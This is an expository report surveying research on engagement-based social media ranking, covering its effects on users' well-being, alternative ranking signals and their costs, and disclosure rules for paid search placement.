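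Rating 20 tweets in a row is tedious, and some people will start answering carelessly, which usually makes a difference look smaller. If a fifth of the ratings in the Twitter audit were random, a true difference of about −0.23 would show up as −0.18. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, and they mixed the two sets of tweets together, so tiredness should have affected both equally. Participants also had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past, which is a less obvious problem.

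The participants were also unusual. Those in the Twitter audit were paid survey-takers willing to install a browser extension. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Platforms' own surveys reach ordinary users, but only those who choose to answer, a bias that *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) also points out.

The small number of posts in these studies most limits what they can show about a better feed. Milli and colleagues could choose ten tweets from only about 20, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, while the real system started with about 1,500 candidates. From that many, a feed based on stated preferences could have suited users much better, and it might have included polite posts from their opponents instead of excluding them altogether.

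### Which posts the gap affects

For a feed as a whole, the gap between engagement and stated preference looks modest. Facebook tends to put the posts people want nearer the top, and Kuaishou's viewers engage more with videos that satisfy them, so it is too strong to claim that engagement ranking generally shows people things they don't want. Still, although Twitter's algorithm used detailed records of each user's behaviour, users rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations above an unranked list.

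The case against engagement ranking is strongest for political posts, particularly angry ones. Users in the Twitter audit preferred the unsorted list for political posts, and the survey's probable errors don't all bias the result in the same direction. The study of young adults' news feeds had similar results on which posts people would rather see less of, but it is too small and selective to show how large the gap is for news in general. For short videos, Meta's figures suggest a large gap and Kuaishou's a smaller one, but the two companies asked different questions.

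These comparisons all use a fairly low standard. A feed can be better than the latest ten posts and still be very different from the ten the user would have picked out of 1,500. None of these studies measured that difference, because outsiders can't see the posts a platform considered and rejected.

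## Whether engagement ranking leaves users worse off

Someone can dislike many of the posts in their feed and still be better off with the feed than without it. To find out whether a ranking harms people, researchers have to run an experiment and measure how people feel afterwards. Comparing heavy users with light users is a poor substitute. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) applied the standard non-experimental methods to their own data in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, the errors went in unpredictable directions and some estimates had the wrong sign.

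Most of the experiments pay people to leave a platform. That removes the ranking along with the ads, friends' photos and event invitations, so any change in mood may have nothing to do with the ranking. Fewer keep people on the platform and change only how it picks and orders posts.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), compares them with users who stayed, in a sample of about 1,600. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people reported spending more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations relative to those who stayed. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised.

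The 2025 paper reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for one week. Since everybody left for at least a week, both groups knew the study was about quitting, so any urge to tell the researchers that quitting felt good should have affected both.

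Participants then said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. The longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

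These are small effects. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, it is as if 4 people in 100 had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook did about 22% as much and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The paper's text attaches these two percentages to the wrong platforms.)

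The participants may also be unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and everyone in it was willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. People who would have demanded much more, because they love the platform or can't stop using it, aren't in the sample.

The researchers tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and others that also rank by engagement. The experiment therefore mostly compared one such app with others. If every engagement-ranked feed lowered people's mood by the same amount, someone who swapped one for another would feel no different, and the experiment would miss most of the harm.

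But an app can also lower people's mood without ranking anything. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, which let Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compare students who had access with students who didn't yet. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a somewhat larger effect than the improvement in mood from leaving it in 2020. In those early years, students looked up each other's profiles, and Facebook had no news feed or algorithm to choose posts for them.

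### Using apps for longer than intended

People can also use an app longer than they want to without feeling noticeably worse. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), with about 2,000 American Android users. They paid some participants to use social media, YouTube and web browsers less for three weeks. These participants kept using them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

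Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own use. The limits were optional, and a person who already scrolled as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set one. On average, people with the tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks. From these responses, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

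This looks a lot like Kleinberg and colleagues' model, with the reflective self setting limits on the impulsive one. If the 31% figure is right, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would prefer to spend about 69. They might still be glad the apps exist, since the 69 minutes could benefit them more than the other 31 harm them.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports how participants felt about 1,445 sessions on social apps. Regret had a correlation of 0.48 with how far people felt they had overrun the time they meant to spend, but only 0.20 with the length of the session. Someone who planned to spend an hour on YouTube might therefore regret it less than someone who meant to spend five minutes and stayed for 20.

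Average regret was highest on YouTube and TikTok and lowest on LinkedIn and X. X also ranks posts by predicted engagement, so this kind of ranking alone may not explain the difference. People may use the apps for different purposes, or open YouTube when they are already putting something off. Neither this study nor *Digital Addiction* varied the ranking, so neither measured how much of the unwanted time a different feed would save.

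### Why people pay to keep what they wish did not exist

The strongest evidence that these services don't leave users worse off is how much money people want in exchange for giving them up. In the 2018 experiment, the median user wanted around $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. The later experiment that compared Facebook with and without ads found a lower figure, about $31 a month. It would be odd for people to ask for that much to give up something that makes them worse off.

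People may want money to stay off Facebook because they value news or contact with relatives, even if it doesn't cheer them up. Habit may also raise the amount they ask for, since people who had spent four weeks off Facebook in 2018 wanted less money to stay off it again. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that an app can also be worth having only because everyone else has it.

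Researchers asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. They then asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own. Some of the choices could have real consequences, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

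The 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues gives these averages for active users, with the present situation set at zero:

| Situation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | $0 | $0 |
| Only this student leaves | −$59 | −$47 |
| Everyone leaves, including this student | +$28 | +$10 |

The average TikTok user would have needed $59 to quit the platform while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to quit together. About six in ten TikTok users and just under half of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform they used. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid an average of $67 for the others to quit.

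By the usual monetary measure, TikTok benefits the average student who uses it by $59. But that figure compares using TikTok with being the only student who doesn't, which is unpleasant mainly because everyone else is on it, sharing jokes and making plans that the student misses. Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off. Both figures are valid, but only the second measures whether TikTok makes students better off.

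This means that using a platform doesn't show that people are better off for it, even if they have perfect self-control. The student has thought about it and correctly decided that it is better to stay. Return visits looked like better evidence than minutes watched, but they don't show a benefit here either. A platform could even raise the price people put on it by making life harder for those who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the same problem affects luxury brands, since not owning one can mark a person as having low status.

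The exact dollar figures deserve some caution. A student who offers $28 to shut down TikTok for a month may partly be expressing disapproval, or may like a shared break that ends before it gets boring. College students also live unusually close to the people they follow. A 50-year-old who uses Instagram to look at gardens probably wouldn't feel left out in the same way.

More importantly for the case against engagement ranking, the students were choosing whether the platform should exist, not how it should order posts. If Instagram listed posts by time, people who weren't on it would still be left out. Ranking could worsen the trap by getting more people to join and stay longer, but nobody has measured by how much.

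### Changing only the ranking

The largest academic test of ranking on Meta's platforms took place around the 2020 election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the usual algorithm, and followed 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram for three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes, including how they felt about the other party, didn't detectably change.

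This experiment's main outcomes were political, so it can't settle whether the ranking affects well-being. A person can become much happier or sadder without changing their political opinions. Some people took the findings as good news about the algorithms, but Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that the journal *Science*, which published part of the research, told Meta that the findings did not exonerate it.

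*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports another experiment, in which users who lost a platform's personalisation algorithm spent 2.5 hours less on the platform over a month, a fall of 35%. They also saw fewer toxic posts, 14 instead of 19, because they spent less time there. The averages work out at about 3.1 toxic posts per hour without personalisation and 2.7 with it.

The drop in use alone doesn't show whether users were better or worse off. They may have regained 2.5 hours that the algorithm had been taking by exploiting their impulses, or they may have given up because finding things they liked became too tedious without it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* gives some support to the second explanation, since it describes users as valuing the algorithm for making preferred content easier to find.

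The experiment on X in 2023 did measure well-being. Gauthier and colleagues asked about it after people had spent seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed:

| Change of feed | Engagement | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological to ranked | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| Ranked to chronological | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The figures are in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on the feed they already used. Only the rise in engagement was statistically significant. Well-being was slightly lower after a switch in either direction, which could be due to chance or to people disliking having to change a setting.

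A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a real effect. The paper's p-values imply that turning the algorithm on could have lowered well-being by as much as 0.10 standard deviations, more than leaving Facebook raised it in either deactivation experiment. Turning it off, the larger of the two comparisons, could plausibly have raised well-being by at most about 0.03 standard deviations. The average user already on X's ranked feed therefore had little to gain in well-being from switching to the chronological feed, at least within seven weeks.

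That doesn't rule out the possibility that the algorithm had harmed participants, since the chronological feed still shows the accounts it led them to follow. About 15% also said they hadn't mostly stuck to their assigned feed, which would make any effect look smaller.

Time order may also be a poor alternative. It favours whoever posts most often, and nobody designed it to improve users' well-being. A better ranking might do so even if time order doesn't, but Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five other rankings over six months in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* and found no effect on well-being.

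### What small averages can miss

An average improvement of 0.060 standard deviations could mean that everybody felt very slightly better. It could also mean that 6 people in 100 improved by a full standard deviation, which would be a big change in their lives, and nobody else changed. Another possibility is that 10 in 100 improved that much and 4 got worse by the same amount, perhaps because those 4 had relied on Facebook as their main contact with other people.

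In the 2020 deactivation experiment, the effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Facebook was larger among people aged 35 and over. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results need replicating, but the Instagram result fits a worry that many people already had. Heavy users didn't gain detectably more from leaving than lighter users did, although one would expect them to if time on the feed caused the harm.

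Most of the trials are also short. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra ads, but the deactivation experiments lasted only four to six weeks. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a trial that tracks the mental health of 700 TikTok users, in which one group turns personalisation off, but only for two weeks. A longer trial wouldn't necessarily find more harm. The benefits of quitting might grow as people slowly rebuild friendships and sleep better, or the initial relief might wear off.

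The hardest problem with these experiments is that they change one person's app but not everyone else's. Someone who leaves Instagram for six weeks benefits from leaving but is also left out, which partly offsets the benefit. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts by people who have learned to write for the algorithm. If the whole network changed, both the exclusion and the style of the posts might change too.

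The effect of social media on a whole generation is difficult to determine. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram improved mood in that age group by about 17% of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of the decline that Instagram caused, because a whole country adopting an app over 15 years is very different from one person giving it up for five extra weeks. The true share could be larger or smaller.

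The college study from 2004 and 2005 avoids part of this problem because it compared whole campuses, including students who never joined. Its effect was larger, but not hugely larger, than the effect of individual deactivation in 2020. Facebook was so different then that the comparison is only suggestive.

### How much to blame on the ranking

A field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, compared turning off personalisation with not using the app at all. Researchers paid participants to do one or the other for four weeks. The results come from the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, which gives no effect sizes.

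People who had turned off Douyin's personalisation for four weeks still used the app less afterwards, and said they worked or studied more efficiently. People who had quit the app for four weeks went back to their old level of use, and their mental health was worse than that of people who had carried on as normal. So personalised ranking seemed to take up more of people's time, while access to the app seemed to improve their mood. The Facebook experiments found the opposite about access, and the difference may be because Douyin is mainly entertainment and people were bored without it.

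The group without personalisation also ended up with a lower opinion of Douyin, so they may have used it less afterwards because a month of badly chosen videos put them off, rather than because they had broken a habit. The improvement in their work is more direct evidence of a benefit, but it is self-reported.

Across these experiments, the best-supported effect of engagement ranking is more time spent on the platform. Some of that extra time is probably unwanted, since many people limit their own use when given an easy way to do so. But ranking also helps people find things they enjoy, and no experiment has yet measured how much of the extra time comes from this and how much is unwanted. A platform could measure this fairly easily by randomly assigning people to ranked or chronological feeds and asking them after some sessions whether they had stayed longer than they meant to.

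There is much less evidence that ranking makes the average person unhappier. On X, any gain in well-being from turning ranking off was too small to detect. The improvements in mood from leaving Facebook and Instagram can't be attributed to ranking, because leaving also removes everything else, and a version of Facebook with no feed seems to have harmed students' mental health. The collective trap is a serious reason to doubt that popular platforms are good for their users, but it would exist under any ranking that kept everyone's friends on the app.

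## Whether ranking by what users value works, and what it costs

A platform can stop ranking purely by engagement without switching to a chronological feed. It can change how it scores posts, for example by adding a prediction of whether the user would call a post worthwhile. Several companies have done this. The changes tend to improve what people say about individual posts but barely affect how people feel overall.

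Much of the industry's experience is unpublished. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports some of it, gathered at a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms, along with evidence from public and leaked documents.

### Adding survey answers to the score

Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. In these surveys, a platform asks a small random sample of viewers about something they have just seen, trains a model to predict their answers, and applies the model to everyone else.

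Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, give the formula for one such system, which they built at Meta for a video feed. If p is the predicted chance that the user would give a positive answer about a video, then

final score = usual score + a, if p is above 0.76

final score = usual score − b × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

and the score stays the same for any p in between. The platform chooses a and b. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.5:

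| Video | Usual score | p | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip that ends on a cliffhanger | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Football highlights | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Bread-baking lesson | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

The survey predictions reverse the order. If p for the cliffhanger clip were 0.40, the clip would keep its score of 1.00 and come second. The researchers set the thresholds using users' answers. They set the upper one so that about 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, and the lower one so that about 60% of demoted videos would deserve the demotion, which means about two in five demotions are mistakes.

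Meta now uses a similar model in Facebook Reels, trained on its survey of viewers' interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the model takes the main ranking system's predictions as inputs. It only has to learn how those predictions relate to survey answers, so a few thousand answers a day can be enough to adjust the whole feed. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, and total engagement rose 5.2%. Meta says retention improved too.

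A score that rewards predicted ratings would be expected to improve ratings. The rise in engagement is more interesting, because it means Meta didn't have to give up activity to get better ratings. But companies mostly launch changes that improve both ratings and engagement. The harder case is a video that people watch to the end and then rate badly, which a company has less reason to demote.

The predictions are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Such predictions are still somewhat useful because a recommender chooses from a huge number of items. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the top 1% of items by prediction would average around the 70th percentile for actual answers. A platform with only 20 posts to rank would gain much less.

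The wording of the question also matters. Workshop participants said that people rarely give less than 4 out of 5 when asked whether something was worth their time, so the answers don't separate good posts from acceptable ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly flattering options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

### Two changes at Facebook

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and conversations between friends and family. Facebook still ranked by engagement but gave more weight to the kinds it thought people valued.

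Cunningham and colleagues report the results from internal documents. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with users whose feeds hadn't changed, which would raise a 20% share to 20.1%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months.

The new objective was also easy to exploit. Congratulations to a cousin on a new baby and a furious reply to a politician both count as comments, and the furious reply is easier to provoke. The Wall Street Journal reported that publishers and political parties on Facebook moved towards outrage. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts.

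Surveys are harder for outsiders to game, because a publisher can't choose who gets asked, but the platform can still choose a convenient question. Participants at the workshop noted that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that it can use to justify a demotion it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

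Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", and tested demoting them. According to internal documents that Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported on in 2020, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. Facebook then adopted a weaker demotion, which left more of those posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by a milder measure, whether people would call them worth their time, cut views of misinformation by 12%.

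### Inferring value from return visits

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, didn't significantly improve the predictions.

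In a 14-day test of the new score, visits per user rose by 0.03%. Users reported 1.36% less content and pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often.

Asking users whether they will return is useful to a platform, but it only partly measures what they value. Someone hooked on cliffhanger clips can truthfully say they will return and still wish they wouldn't. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict visits could end up with another measure of engagement.

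Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate habit from value without asking anybody. They assume that a moreish session tempts people back soon afterwards, while a useful one keeps bringing them back for longer. A user's rate of visits at any moment is

visit rate = base rate + Σ [m × β₁ × e^(−β₁s) + u × β₂ × e^(−β₂s)]

The sum covers all past sessions. For each one, s is the time since the session, m is how moreish it was, and u is how useful it was. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

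Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, with time measured in days. One session is mostly moreish (m = 0.4, u = 0.1) and another is mostly useful (m = 0.1, u = 0.4). Each adds this much to the daily rate of visits:

| Time since the session | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The sessions differ in timing, but each directly prompts half a visit on average, so a platform that counted only visits would rate them equally.

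In simulations, the method recovered both quantities, and ranking by estimated usefulness did as well as possible. Ranking by engagement gave users about half as much value when more moreish items tended to be even slightly less useful. But the method needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 sets of 1,000 visits, all from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits, so a platform would have to pool data from similar people.

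The method also depends on habits fading quickly, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Social pressure causes the same problem. The students who would have paid to shut TikTok down for everyone kept using it because their friends did, and the method would count years of steady visits as evidence that TikTok was useful to them.

### Allowing for temptation

Even a platform that knew exactly what its users valued couldn't just recommend the items they valued most, because users might not choose them. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

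Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every option two values. Enrichment is what the user really gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose λ is 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
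|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Off the platform: studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary achieves nothing, because the user will still gamble. The science show is the best recommendation, since it is tempting enough to draw the user away from gambling and is worth 6 to them. If the user would otherwise study, the science show does harm, because it replaces studying, which is worth 9. The platform should then recommend nothing, or the documentary, which the user will ignore. Adding options can also make things worse. If the platform offers cat videos next to the science show, the user picks the cat videos.

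Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows these values does best by recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round, counting what the user gets if they turn it down. This strategy beat both ranking by clicks and ranking by user ratings in simulations, including one based on film ratings from the website MovieLens. But the simulated users followed the researchers' own model of choice. MovieLens also does not record which recommended films users passed over, so the researchers constructed that data.

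A real platform would have to find out what its users would otherwise be doing, perhaps with short surveys. It would also have to be willing to act on the answers, even though a platform funded by ads earns nothing from a student who goes back to studying.

The approach suits films and long videos better than social feeds, where users have more or less consumed a post by the time they can decide whether to choose it.

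### Keeping creators on the platform

Recommendations to one user can affect what is available to others. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz illustrate this in *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024) with an example of two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator, three prefer the second, and a creator leaves if its audience is smaller than four.

Suppose a platform has eight users and two creators. Five users prefer the first creator, three prefer the second, and each gets a value of 10 from their favourite. If the platform gives everyone their favourite, the total is 80, but the second creator then leaves because three users are too small an audience. Those three users get only 4 each from the remaining creator, so the total falls to 62 in every later period. If one of the other five users would get 9 from the second creator, the platform can send that user there and keep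 both creators, with a total of 79.

The person who gets 9 instead of 10 is in the same position as someone steered to a slightly worse product, except that other users benefit instead of an advertiser. A platform could easily misuse the argument by describing almost any favoured creator as important to the system's long-term health. The platform would also need good forecasts of who was about to leave. The paper proposes a research programme, and its example assumes that the platform knows everyone's preferences.

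### Ranking for approval across divides

Other proposals favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 35% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, by 40% to 35%. A platform that scores posts by the less enthusiastic group's approval would rank the second post higher, by 35% to 10%.

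X uses a related method to decide which user-written fact-checks to show under posts. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. A score that rewards approval from both sides is also harder to game with outrage, because an attack that pleases one side usually puts off the other. Some versions use a language model to look for qualities such as curiosity or hostility in the text instead of measuring approval. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into ranking objectives of this kind.

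Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the idea on X before the 2024 US election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of the average feed.

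For one week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen part of a group of 727 people. In a parallel experiment with 529 others, it added more such posts. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder.

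Users surveyed inside the feed also reported anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when the hostile posts were gone. By the end of the study the effect on emotions had disappeared, so people may feel better while scrolling without feeling better in general.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement. But participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, about a sixth less than the control group's 4.96%, and reshared 0.46%, more than a third less than the control group's 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance in a study of this size, but a company would want to rule out a real decline before changing the feed for everybody.

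Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. It covered five rankings:

| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
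| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades.

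Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking may therefore not have been the best even at keeping people on X.

But users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop was largest for Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people didn't follow. The feed that both upranked bridging posts and downranked toxic ones had the best combination of results. It reduced hostility by 0.042 with no significant drop in user experience, although its effect on hostility wasn't clearly different from that of upranking alone.

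Both experiments probably understate what a platform could do. They changed feeds only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones, and the people writing the posts had no reason to adapt. If X itself demoted hostile posts, politicians might write fewer of them, but they might also learn to write ones that the classifier misses.

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Effects this small are hard to detect. A simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of finding a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Narrower aims are more realistic. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers to teenagers but found it hard to improve teenagers' general well-being.

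### Letting users ask

Platforms could also avoid much of this guesswork by letting users say what they want. Most already have buttons such as "see less", but on most platforms no more than a few percent of users use any control besides following accounts. One platform increased use of a control as much as tenfold by making it easier to find.

Whether a setting is on by default often matters more than whether users can change it. When Meta tested hiding like counts on posts, 0.72% of people turned the feature on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was on from the start.

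A control that few people use can still improve the feed for others. Facebook used people's clicks on the X in the corner of a post to train a model that predicted dislikes. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3%, and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Meta (2022) describes a similar use of its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, which produce far fewer data points than likes. Organised groups can also use these buttons to bury posts they oppose. Some platforms limit how much such signals count.

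Buttons are a crude way to express a preference. Someone who presses "see less" on a post about an election might be tired of politics, of that candidate or of the friend who shared it. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a way for users to control a recommender in ordinary language, so that someone could ask for less national politics but still get news about the local school board. The request becomes a term in the ranking score, alongside the predictions of engagement.

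Written requests remove the ambiguity, but people who don't press a button may not write a sentence either. Workshop participants raised this objection, and the YouTube Shorts users who tried Compass rarely asked it to change anything. Written requests might still work better than buttons if one request stays in effect for months.

Recent changes to large platforms mostly add these signals to engagement ranking without replacing it. ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook added links for searching by topic and encouraged people to press "Not Interested" on low-quality AI-generated videos. The same update showed people 50% more videos posted that day, whether or not they had asked for newer videos. X also still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

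### What the platform gives up

People use social media less when platforms abandon engagement ranking altogether. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

Adding other signals reduces engagement much less, and engagement may recover over time. YouTube once demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

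Facebook found the same pattern in reverse when it removed several quality measures, including ones that penalised clickbait, from some users' rankings. After a month those users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube's change would probably have looked like a mistake at that point. The stronger demotion of posts rated "bad for the world" may also have been a mistake, but Facebook dropped it after early tests, so nobody found out whether visits would have recovered.

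A small improvement in retention can make up for a noticeable loss of viewing. Suppose a platform loses 4% of its users each month, so the average user stays for 25 months. A new ranking cuts daily viewing by 2% but lowers the monthly loss to 3.9%, which extends the average stay to 25.6 months. Total viewing per user rises by about 0.5%. But the company sees the 2% loss at once, and the gain arrives over the following two years.

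None of the academic field tests measured advertising revenue. Time on the site is only a rough substitute for it, because advertisers might pay more to appear beside less hostile posts, or less if people click on fewer ads. Platforms already demote some content partly to satisfy advertisers. The effect on revenue would be different if platforms charged users instead.

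## Whether labels, separation and legal duties protect users

Demoting hostile posts in a feed does not stop sellers from paying to be ranked first. Lawmakers have mostly responded to paid placement by requiring labels. Other proposals would separate ads from the results, screen out the worst ads, or give platforms legal duties to their users.

### What disclosure law requires

In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that seven search companies were putting ads into their results without clear labels. In reply, FTC staff (2002) decided against recommending formal action but asked search engines to label any site that had paid for a higher position. They considered the label "Sponsored Links" a step in the right direction and "Spotlight" too ambiguous. They also wanted search engines to explain paid inclusion, in which a site pays to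 be in the search index, and to disclose any effect it had on ranking.

The FTC's reply cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users had not heard that search engines took such payments. Once told, 80% said disclosure was important, but 56% said clear labels would not affect whether they used a search engine. Labels may therefore do little to make users leave a search engine.

The FTC had seen compliance decline by 2013, according to The Next Web's *FTC tells search engines to better distinguish between search results and advertisements* (2013). It wrote to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, such as shopping and travel sites. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry on the Need to Distinguish* reports that the agency recommended more prominent shading or a border around ads. In a cover letter to the specialised sites, Engle (2013), the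 FTC's associate director for advertising practices, asked them to make clear when results were "based at least in part on payment by a third party". That wording would cover payments that affect the ranking score as well as payments for a reserved slot. The letters are guidance, but they are based on a legal ban on deceptive practices.

Since May 2022, a more specific rule in European Union consumer law has banned search results that don't clearly disclose ads or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. A higher commission in return for a better position counts as payment, so the rule covers the visibility programmes that booking sites sell to hotels. It doesn't obviously cover a site that ranks a hotel lower because the hotel's guests often book elsewhere, since nobody has paid for that change.

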